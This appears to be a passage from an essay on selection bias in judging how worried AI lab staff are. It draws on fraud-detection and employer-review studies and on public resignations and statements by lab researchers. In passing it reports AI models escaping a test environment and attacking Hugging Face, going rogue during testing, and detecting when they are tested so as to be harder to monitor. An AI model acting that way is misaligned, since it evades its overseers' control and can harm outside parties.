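share of companies caught = share committing fraud × chance that a fraud is caught

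If 3% of companies are caught committing fraud, it may be that 4% commit it and three-quarters of those are caught, or that 30% commit it and only a tenth of those are caught. More data on exposed frauds can't show which is true. Researchers can get closer to an answer by studying a group of companies whose chance of being caught suddenly rises while the amount of fraud stays the same.

The clients of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms, became such a group by accident. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies. When Enron collapsed in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. Andersen went out of business, so they had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists and investors were also looking for similar frauds.

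The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies before the scandal, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud those clients had already begun. Suppose investigators catch 60 of 1,000 former Andersen clients and 20 of 1,000 other companies. Under these assumptions, the 60 are all the fraudsters in the Andersen group, and the other group should also contain about 60. Only 20 of those were caught, so the normal chance of detection is 20/60, or one in three.

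The real comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. It counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The estimated chance of detection ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of fraud. The economists' preferred figure was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, based on the two definitions that best suit the method. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck summarised the result as "three times as much detected fraud" in the former Andersen companies.

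Both assumptions could be wrong. If Andersen had attracted unusually crooked clients, the method would overestimate hidden fraud. The economists checked eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, and the two groups looked alike. The other assumption is almost certainly too strong, because even frightened auditors miss some fraud. But that means the normal chance of detection is lower than 33%, so the estimate of hidden fraud is too low.

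In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives a true rate of about 10%, three times the rate of exposed cases.

The economists got this result without persuading anyone who had stayed silent to talk. They needed an outside event that made one group more likely to be exposed, for reasons unrelated to how much that group was hiding. A change in employment contracts or whistleblower law might serve the same purpose at AI labs.

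### Employer reviews, voluntary and prompted

Fraud reporting is an imperfect comparison because employees who see no fraud don't go to the press to say so, whereas people who leave AI labs unworried may post that AI will probably be fine. Employer reviews are a closer comparison because every employee has an opinion of the job, whether good, bad or middling.

Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers from one to five stars, lets new visitors read a few items and then asks them to submit a review before they read more. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues used this policy in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews* to compare people who wrote a review to get access with people who volunteered one. They had 188,623 American reviews from 2013 to 2016.

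Volunteers gave more extreme ratings. About 8.3% of them gave one star, compared with 6.4% of the prompted reviewers, and about 31% gave five stars, compared with 26%. The two biases nearly cancelled out in the average, which was only 0.02 stars higher among volunteers, or 0.03 after adjusting for age, education and similar traits. But the biases still changed how some industries ranked. Advertising and marketing ranked above consulting as a place to work in the voluntary reviews, but below it in the prompted ones.

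Taking the prompted reviews as the benchmark, one-star employees were about 1.3 times as likely as everyone else to appear among the volunteers. This selection ratio is far below the 30 in the worked example of leavers, but it is probably an underestimate, because the prompted reviewers had also chosen to visit the site and could have closed the page. *Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017), an earlier analysis for Glassdoor of about 116,000 reviews, found a larger effect on the worst ratings. The policy reduced the share of one-star reviews by 3.6 percentage points and that of five-star reviews by 2.1. Glassdoor had an interest in showing that its policy worked, but in both analyses people with moderate views were under-represented among the volunteers.

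To get a benchmark without self-selection, Marinescu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 639 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They told some participants to rate their main employer or lose their payment, and nobody dropped out. They let others decline without penalty, and a third of them declined when there was no extra reward. The forced ratings averaged 4.02 stars, and the voluntary ones about 3.45.

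The gap is too large to be explained by contented employees staying silent alone. If the two groups started out with the same opinions, the third who declined would have to average almost 5.2 stars, on a scale that stops at five. Either chance widened the gap, as it can with only about 50 people in each group, or having a choice changed the ratings people gave. When the researchers offered an extra 15 cents on top of a 20-cent payment, 84% agreed to write a review and the gap shrank to about 0.3 stars, which is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of that size.

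The draft also found that both very high and very low ratings were overrepresented on Glassdoor, but only low ratings were in the experiment. The researchers suspect that some employers encourage happy staff to post on Glassdoor, much as a lab's press office encourages happy staff to give talks. In the journal version, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, voluntary ratings were more extreme in the experiment as well. It would be unwise to rely on the exact shape of the distribution, but the claim that voluntary opinions differ from those of the whole group looks solid.

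### The reasons people give when they leave

Employees who quit can also give a reason but conceal the real one. Many companies hold exit interviews, in which a departing employee explains the decision to a manager or human resources. The employee may need a reference and has little to gain from honesty.

*A Study of Exit Interviews*, by Zarandona and Camuso (1985), compared the reasons employees gave their company when they left with the reasons they gave about 18 months later. The share blaming pay and benefits fell from 38% in the exit interviews to 12% in the follow-up, while the share blaming their supervisor rose from 4% to 24%.

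The later answers could be wrong, since memories change and someone who has spent 18 months in a better job may have come to think worse of the old boss. But the answers shifted from a reason that offends nobody to one that might lose the person a reference, which is what we would expect if the exit interview had discouraged frankness.

This probably applies to AI labs more directly than anything about fraud, because it concerns departures themselves. A researcher who says they left for "a great new opportunity" may have been frightened or furious, and counting only the leavers who mention catastrophe would miss that person. A few leavers might also emphasise catastrophic risk because, in some circles, it sounds like a nobler reason to leave than a dull project and an irritating manager. A confidential conversation a year or two later would help with both problems.

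### From wrongdoing to forecasts

If a civil servant sees a colleague take a bribe, an investigator can establish whether it happened, but two colleagues who disagree about p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, can't prove each other wrong because they are making forecasts.

This difference might make worried lab staff quieter than federal employees. In the 2010 survey, 74% said concern about having enough proof would affect their decision to report wrongdoing, twice as many as chose the fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal. No one can have that kind of proof about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. There is also often no office to report a forecast to, since a high p(doom) isn't an allegation against anybody. But that also makes a forecast less risky to voice. An employee can say that AI might kill everyone without revealing a secret or accusing a colleague of a crime,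 and the leaders of some labs say it too.

In 1992, 78% of federal employees who saw a danger to public health or safety reported it, as did 52% of those who saw waste from a badly managed programme. These are the federal categories nearest to an AI employee's worry. The Board considered bad management the more subjective judgement, and 70% of the people who saw it saw it in another part of their agency, where they might have misunderstood what was happening. About half of those who saw it still reported it, so uncertainty doesn't stop everyone from reporting, at least to a supervisor.

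Federal observers were more than 50 times as likely to tell their supervisor as to tell the media. At AI labs, worried stayers of the kind Hirschman described would probably also take their fears to managers long before the press. Incentives should matter at a lab too, but we can't infer from healthcare rewards of tens of millions of dollars how much a given amount of stock would quieten a researcher.

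The finding about silence applies only partly to AI labs. In the federal surveys, every silent observer had, by definition, seen something wrong, and few thought it trivial. That isn't true of silent lab staff, so although the surveys show that people with serious concerns often keep quiet, they don't show that most silent lab staff have such concerns.

None of these studies gives a selection ratio that can be used directly in the formula for AI labs. The comparisons above give ratios of about 1.3 for one-star reviews, 2.2 for public dangers against petty abuses of office, and four for healthcare frauds against others, all far below 30. But an anonymous review takes five minutes and a word with a supervisor not much longer, whereas a resignation post can end a career at a company, and riskier or more demanding acts may well select more strongly. The ratio also depends just as much on how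 often unworried people speak up, which neither the federal surveys nor the fraud studies could measure. A ratio of 30 remains possible, but anyone who wants to use it should explain why leaving an AI lab selects for opinion so much more strongly than rating an employer does.

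## Public resignations from AI labs, counted against all departures

The table lists eleven people who left a leading AI lab between May 2023 and early October 2026 and whose objections became public. It includes the best-known cases but isn't complete, since other researchers, particularly at Google, have also resigned over safety.

| Who and when | Job | Stated reason | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
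| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Google, AI research | To speak freely about the dangers | Catastrophic risk |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | OpenAI, governance research | The company was racing towards something it wasn't ready for | Catastrophic risk and company conduct |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI, co-head of Superalignment | Products came before safety | Company conduct |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | OpenAI, senior adviser on AGI readiness | Limits on what he could publish; no lab was ready | Catastrophic risk and company conduct |
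| Steven Adler, late 2024 (announced January 2025) | OpenAI, safety lead | The race between labs, with alignment unsolved | Catastrophic risk |
| Tom Cunningham, 2025 | OpenAI, economic research | Research was turning into advocacy | Company conduct |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic, safeguards | A world in peril; pressure to set values aside | Several crises, AI among them |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | OpenAI, research | Advertising in ChatGPT | Company conduct |
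| Alex Turner, June 2026 | Google DeepMind, safety | A deal with the Pentagon | Company conduct |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic, pretraining | A race to superintelligence | Catastrophic risk and company conduct |
| David Robinson, reported October 2026 | OpenAI, transparency work on the safety team | Too little care for such powerful systems | Company conduct |

Catastrophic risk is central to five of the eleven complaints, but those five differ. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton left Google so that he could talk about risk, after deciding that general AI might arrive much sooner than he had thought. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quoted Adler, who had been at OpenAI for four years, as "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondering whether humanity would last long enough for him to need retirement savings. Adler mostly blamed the race between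 labs, in which a lab that wants to be careful has to keep up with others that cut corners.

Kokotajlo's views are near the extreme. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that his p(doom) was 70%, and that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that he made only one specific complaint in the article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer thought confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges had so little detail.

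Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Someone with a p(doom) of 2% could have written that as honestly as someone at 50%. The reasons Robinson published in The Atlantic are also compatible with either estimate. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but could no longer safely work that way, as shown by its failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He wants labs to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson presumably thinks a disaster is possible, since nobody would recommend such safeguards for a harmless product, but his argument doesn't require it to be likely.

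A few of the cases, such as Turner's, have nothing to do with catastrophe. Cunningham, an economist, complained in a parting message to colleagues that his team was drifting from research into advocacy for the company. WIRED later reported the message.

Journalists often group such cases together anyway. In February, Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who had publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. They included Hitzig, who announced her resignation in the New York Times and compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's, and Sharma, who posted a two-page letter and planned to study poetry. Sharma's letter, which Gizmodo quotes, blamed the world's peril "not just" on AI or bioweapons but on a series of interconnected crises, so it is hard to tell how much of his alarm was about AI.

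CNN (2026) also included Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, in its account of that week's departures. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce pornography. OpenAI fired her, accusing her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". "Safety" at an AI company can mean preventing human extinction or keeping pornography away from users, so readers may learn nothing about p(doom) from a headline about a safety executive's exit.

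Seven of the eleven people in the table worked on safety, governance or preparing for AGI. In Olson's count, safety staff were 3.4% of the workforce. If that share is roughly right for the whole period, a safety employee was about 50 times as likely as any other employee to be in the table. This selection ratio compares employees by job. The ratio for worried employees could be quite different, since journalists probably pay more attention to someone with "safety" in their job title. The eleven were also hand-picked. Still, the result suggests that large selection ratios, which studies of other workplaces did not find, can occur at AI labs.

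### Estimating how many people leave

None of these companies publishes a list of the people who leave. The best public figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that says it tracks over 650 million professionals. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported the results for people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The yearly rates in the last column assume that people left at a steady pace.

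| Company | Still there after two years | Implied leavers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Fortune (2025) likened OpenAI's attrition rate to that of large technology companies, so even the lab with the most famous resignations was losing people at a fairly ordinary pace.

Applying these rates to the latest headcounts for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind gives about 2,000 departures a year. That is probably too high, because Anthropic and OpenAI were smaller for most of the past year, so 1,500 may be a better guess. It is still only a guess, because the people SignalFire followed joined before most of today's staff, and a salesperson hired in 2026 may stay longer or shorter than a researcher hired in 2022.

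In the year to early October 2026, five people in the table left these three companies. Two of them, Hitzig and Turner, were not warning of catastrophe. If we count the other three, Sharma, Coxon and Robinson, and allow for a couple of warnings that few people noticed, there were perhaps five public warnings among 1,500 leavers, or one in 300. In the worked example of a company with 1,000 staff, the rate was one in 37, so real leavers seem to give public warnings far less often than those in the example.

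It is tempting to conclude that hardly any leavers are worried. But the number of warnings depends on two unknowns, as the number of exposed frauds did:

public warnings = leavers × share who are worried × chance that a worried leaver speaks out

If one worried leaver in ten speaks out, five warnings imply 50 worried leavers, or 3% of everyone who left. If only one in 100 does, they imply 500, or a third. The count is consistent with either rate. Unvested stock and non-disparagement terms might easily lower the rate from one in ten to one in 100.

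### Where the quiet leavers go

Many senior people leave without giving a public warning. The newsletter Obsolete covered several such departures from OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder who led its alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, its safety lead, left that November. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, left abruptly during a fundraising round and founded Thinking Machines, which Weng and later Schulman joined.

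Two of these three had run safety work at OpenAI, so they presumably had views on the danger. Schulman wrote that he wanted to focus more on alignment, and that a lack of support for such research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. That could be true, or it could be the kind of polite answer people give in exit interviews.

Weng's next move is even harder to interpret. She left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, citing her health and a wish for a more focused job. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Coxon resigned a few weeks later in protest against the race towards self-improving AI. Weng may be less worried than Coxon, or she may think the work will happen anyway and that someone with her background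 should be doing it.

Moves between labs are common. In 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported Zeki's estimate that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the latest year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

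Engineers may move to Anthropic for reasons other than safety. SignalFire found that they were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. Some surely chose Anthropic for its more cautious reputation. But SignalFire expected some of this pattern, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff who were ready to move. Nearly as many people left DeepMind for Meta as for Anthropic. Meta had been offering enormous salaries, and fear of human extinction seems unlikely to have been their reason for going there.

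A count of departures also misses people who change jobs inside a company. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring and announced that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. The team had lost two heads in under a year, but both had stayed at OpenAI. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry's move was particularly alarming, because he had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

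### The 2024 exodus from OpenAI's safety teams

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the long-term safety of AGI and only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named ten people who had left besides Kokotajlo, including Schulman, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had led the Superalignment team with Leike.

The group lost 14 of its 30 people, most of them within about eight months. At the company-wide rate in SignalFire's data, a group that size would lose about four people in eight months. If people left independently of one another at that rate, 14 departures would almost never happen by chance.

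This comparison is rough, though. The figure of 30 is an estimate by one former employee, Kokotajlo, who was a critic of the company. People also noticed this group because so many had left it, and in a company with many teams, the one with the highest departure rate will always look bad beside the average. OpenAI's other teams had an unusual year too, after the board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive. A fair test would compare the safety staff with OpenAI's other research teams over the same months, but OpenAI has not published turnover by team. The safety staff probably left faster than most of their colleagues, but the claim that they left four times as fast is much less certain.

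Their reasons for leaving are less certain than their number. Kokotajlo described them as "people sort of individually giving up". He couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks, which Brundage's later complaint supports. Schulman's statement, taken at face value, doesn't fit Kokotajlo's account. Others may have left because OpenAI dissolved their team, Superalignment, after Leike resigned, though some members moved to other OpenAI teams where they could do similar work.

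Goldman's article names ten people but quotes a resignation statement from only one, Leike. Sutskever was reportedly a driving force behind the attempt to remove Altman, but he had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety by January 2025, when Nolan wrote about Adler. If the people whose job was to think about losing control of AI mostly left without a public warning, a worried engineer in another department would probably be no more likely to give one.

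The wider staff seem to have felt differently about the company. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. More people made that threat than have ever resigned from AI labs with a warning about safety. Platformer thought they wanted to work at a more ordinary start-up and were partly motivated by stock that might be worth millions of dollars. By June 2024 most of them seemed content. As Maya showed, someone can be content with an employer and still have a high p(doom), but these employees clearly didn't think Altman's return was a disaster they had to prevent.

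### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI. He told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months, but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, mentions a report that he joined in July and critics who say he stayed six weeks.

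*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the whole thread. Coxon first accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He then predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power, and claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

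He then asked why such people keep building, and gave a different answer for each company. He said many staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

In the last three posts he called this a hubristic gamble that no company should start from its own Slack workspace. He thought American labs had become more likely to agree to slow down after an AI attack on the company Hugging Face, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the labs to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

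He sounded more moderate in the interviews that followed. He told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", but according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he worries about future systems and doesn't think today's are an immediate threat to civilisation. He told Axios that models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes them harder to monitor, and that talk inside the industry sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He also called the word "doom" kind of silly. Gizmodo reported that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe.

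Coxon doesn't give his own p(doom) in the thread. He is plainly worried, since he thought the danger was greater than that of any other human activity and gave up his job over it. But his most widely quoted sentence is about other people's beliefs. The headline of *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME interview, attributes the fear to Coxon himself, and he was better placed to know his own fear than other people's beliefs.

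Coxon's account also contains a tension. If many people at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes, it is hard to see how "the people building AI" in general can earnestly believe that it may kill us all. Coxon could reply that they accept the possibility in the abstract but don't feel it, which is common (most people think of their own death this way). But someone who read only the third post would probably imagine that they felt something closer to dread.

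Reporting can easily drop such qualifications. Coxon wrote that "many" at OpenAI had not internalised the stakes, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported him as saying this of OpenAI's "staff".

### What a leaver can know about colleagues

A leaver who describes their own fears gives us evidence about one rather unusual person, but their account of colleagues' views is closer to an informal poll. That account may cover dozens of people who would never speak to a journalist, including people who stayed, so in principle it avoids much of the selection that makes resignation posts misleading. Coxon may have heard the honest views of more AI researchers than any pollster has.

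The colleagues an employee hears from are not a random sample. Employees get to know their own teammates and the coworkers they like, who tend to share their interests. They also hear more about a subject from colleagues who enjoy it than from those it bores.

Suppose Priya works at the hypothetical company with 200 worried employees and 800 others. She knows 50 colleagues well, and worried people are three times as likely as others to be among them because she is worried too. About 21 of the 50 will be worried, or 43%, though the true share in the company is 20%. If her worried friends bring up the danger of AI every week and the others do so every ten weeks, about 88% of her conversations about it will be with worried people.

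This is the same 88% as in the example of the leavers, because a factor of three for friendship times a factor of ten for talkativeness gives the same selection ratio of 30. Priya can sincerely and accurately report what she has heard and still give her listeners a badly wrong idea of the company. She could correct for this by thinking about her quieter colleagues, but people are not very good at that. Psychologists have found that most people overestimate how many others share their opinions, which they call the false consensus effect.

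Coxon worked in pretraining, so he presumably knew far more researchers than salespeople. That matters less if he meant researchers when he said "the people building AI", but readers who took the phrase to mean lab staff in general were applying his remark to thousands of people he had probably never met. Colleagues who knew he was frightened may also have been more likely to tell him their own fears, or to agree with him out of politeness.

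These biases would all make colleagues look more like the person describing them. A leaver's report that colleagues *disagree* is therefore more convincing, and Coxon's remark about OpenAI is a report of that kind. He had also been there for well over two years, against a few months at Anthropic, so he knew its staff better. (He might have exaggerated their complacency, since people who quit in protest have some reason to find their colleagues complacent.)

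Kokotajlo gave a similar picture of OpenAI two years earlier. He warned of groupthink among those who remained, and said that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He was not surprised that companies concluded that winning the race would be good for humanity. Neither man measured his colleagues' views, but both had every reason to claim their colleagues' support, and both still described a company where many people were less alarmed than they were. This is decent evidence that the typical OpenAI employee is less worried than the ones who resign in public.

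Coxon's report about Anthropic is weaker. He said the stakes are "well-understood", but a person can understand what would be lost in a catastrophe and still think it unlikely. The Wall Street Journal also reported him as saying that many colleagues in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame". Those words show that people expect something momentous soon, which could be a catastrophe or a triumph.

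Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, knows many lab employees but isn't one. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) wrote that many of them genuinely hold views like Coxon's, and that they are a substantial group but perhaps not a majority. Informal impressions probably can't give a more precise estimate. Lambert also thinks that many lab staff, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch and that their "religious energy" distorts their forecasts. He bases this on a common agreement among his friends who don't work at Anthropic or OpenAI, who may be as unrepresentative as Coxon's circle.

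### A million views or 169 million

By 13 September Coxon's post had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, by paddo's count, against 6.1 million views for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon's post received about 96% of the three posts' combined views, though a view only means the post appeared on someone's screen. The public is in effect hearing from one person who left, so a list of eleven names gives a misleading impression of how many people shaped its opinion.

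There are at least three explanations for the difference. One is the backlash against data centres that Lichtenberg pointed to. Lambert also stresses timing, but points to events within AI. He argues that years of earlier warnings had little effect, and that people became more receptive after OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, and the attack on Hugging Face. paddo credits the replies, because senior people still at the labs publicly agreed with Coxon, which had not happened after earlier resignations. These explanations are compatible, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. The replies may also be partly a result of the attention, since people are more likely to answer a post that is widely read.

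Some of the attention was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story about Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Sceptics saw a campaign, but Lambert, who thinks Coxon acted in good faith, calls it normal, opportunistic media coordination. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance, but doubts that anyone involved knew how widely the thread would spread.

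Lambert mainly criticizes what the public took from it. "Fear sells", he writes, because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. As a result, the views that reached the general public were some of the most extreme ones about AI, which give a moderate probability to mass extinction. He considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but thinks that AI could well cause disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that people should weigh these against the benefits. He also complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. An employee who fears a terrible cyberattack and puts extinction at one in a million is worried about AI by most standards, but that view is unlikely to make headlines.

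This is a good argument against treating the most famous resignation as typical, but it doesn't show that Coxon was wrong about his colleagues. A claim can spread because it is frightening and also be true. paddo makes a similar point about the press arrangements, which explain how people came to see the thread but have no bearing on whether it is accurate. If Sharma's post had drawn 169 million views and Coxon's 1 million, we would know just as much about what Anthropic's staff believe, though most people would have a different impression of those beliefs.

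However, attention may affect who speaks next. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, observed that researchers can now leave with great fanfare if they choose, and that people treat even a quiet exit as a signal. Worried employees who followed Coxon's thread learned that one resignation can reach senators within two days, but that gives no reason to speak to someone leaving out of boredom or for more money at Meta. If the hope of being heard persuades more worried leavers to speak, the selection ratio will rise even if nobody's beliefs change. Robinson's essay appeared less than four weeks after Coxon's thread, which may be a coincidence.

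## Open letters and public statements by people still employed

Many of the people who publicly agreed with Coxon still worked at an AI lab. Nobody has to resign to post a reply or sign a letter, so statements by current employees avoid the selection effect of leaving, but not that of speaking publicly, which accounted for a factor of 20 in the worked example's selection ratio of 30. If 20% of a company's staff are worried, a ratio of 20 means that 83% of the current employees who speak would be worried, compared with 88% of the people who leave and speak.

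Current employees also answer to managers, so they probably say mostly what their company will tolerate, which varies by company.

### The replies to Coxon

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's post about what AI builders believe 83 minutes after it appeared, according to timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. TechSpot reported that he considered the risk from current models low.

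Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves), agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes his claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg described Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had already left the company. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems. He had planned to write about his decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation made him want to say more. This is direct evidence that a widely read resignation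 statement can prompt another former employee to speak.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and not in reply to Coxon. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from 29 September, took the estimate from that video. Palisade was collecting testimony from people worried about AI, so employees who weren't worried would have had little reason to take part.

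| Who | Job | Own view | View of colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, alignment science lead | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | "We" believe AI could kill everyone |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic, scalable oversight lead | No number | Developers believe extinction is possible; senior staff worry more |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, technical staff | No number; sees no viable plan for self-improving AI | Coxon's view is common among her peers |
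| Drake Thomas | Anthropic, technical staff | No number; scared | Many would give up equity for slightly better odds of survival |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI, technical staff | Doesn't know his probability of extinction; finds the pace terrifying | None given |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind, research scientist | At least 10% chance of extinction, no deadline | None given |
| Joe Benton | Left Anthropic's safety team in August | No number; humanity may not survive | Many are terrified |

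Only Hubinger and Nanda gave a number. At least four of the seven (Hubinger, Marks, Nanda and Benton) work or have worked on safety, so they come from the few percent of staff one would expect to be most worried.

Their reports about colleagues have the same weakness as Coxon's, since people mostly hear from those who share their interests. Hubinger managed Benton at Anthropic, so their reports may also describe some of the same colleagues. Benton wrote that these "are not fringe views inside these companies", but the evidence he gave was that three chief executives had called extinction risk a global priority, which is a poor guide to what their staff believe.

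Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind over Google's deal with the Pentagon, also replied. He wrote that Coxon was right and that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. So someone who gives an unrelated reason for quitting may still have strong views about catastrophe, or at least about how many colleagues fear it.

Marks's claim about seniority is the most informative of these remarks. If it is true, ordinary employees are less worried than the senior people whom journalists quote, though the senior people's worry may be more alarming because they know more about what is coming. For example, if 60% of Anthropic's 500 most senior staff and 15% of the other 4,800 were worried, someone who talked only to senior staff would hear worry from most of them, even though only 19% of the company was worried. Marks gave no figures, but this pattern would make sense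 at a company where most senior people joined early and most junior people joined after 2024.

### Why nobody seems to have disagreed

The replies to Coxon weren't independent. Wolfe was answering Hubinger rather than Coxon, and Wang and Thomas posted later that day. Once the head of a team has told millions of people that AI may kill everyone, agreeing is much safer for others. Some of those who followed may have been hiding the same fear for years. Others may have been in what economists call an information cascade, which Lichtenberg also discussed, where people see enough others endorse a belief that they copy them instead of weighing their own evidence.

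This problem doesn't apply to a post that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, made a few hours before Coxon's thread. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quoted Clark as saying that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were "moving too fast" and was "honestly not sure". His statement is milder than Hubinger's and concerns speed rather than extinction.

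No named current employee of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind seems to have publicly answered Coxon by arguing that the danger is small. The prominent rejection reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) came from a Pentagon official, who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The nearest thing to evidence of dissent within the labs is Coxon's own complaint that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in the stakes.

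The lack of public statements from unworried Anthropic employees is weak evidence about how many there are. If 4,000 employees were unworried and each had a one in 4,000 chance of saying so publicly, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them did. The true chance for each employee may be even lower, because anyone who spoke up would have been telling an alarmed public to relax, contradicting senior colleagues by name, and inviting the reply that they only wanted to protect their stock.

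Zeteo gathered nine warnings from the 72 hours around Coxon's resignation. Excluding Coxon and Turner, they came from at most seven current employees, out of roughly 15,000 at the three main labs.

Reporters have spoken to more people than that in private. VandeHei and Allen talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November Axios cited more than two dozen sources for the claim that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release. Anonymity removes much of the risk of speaking, but people with something troubling to report are still more likely to talk to a journalist.

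### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon spoke, a much larger group of employees from several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of three short paragraphs. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI would then advance faster than people could understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

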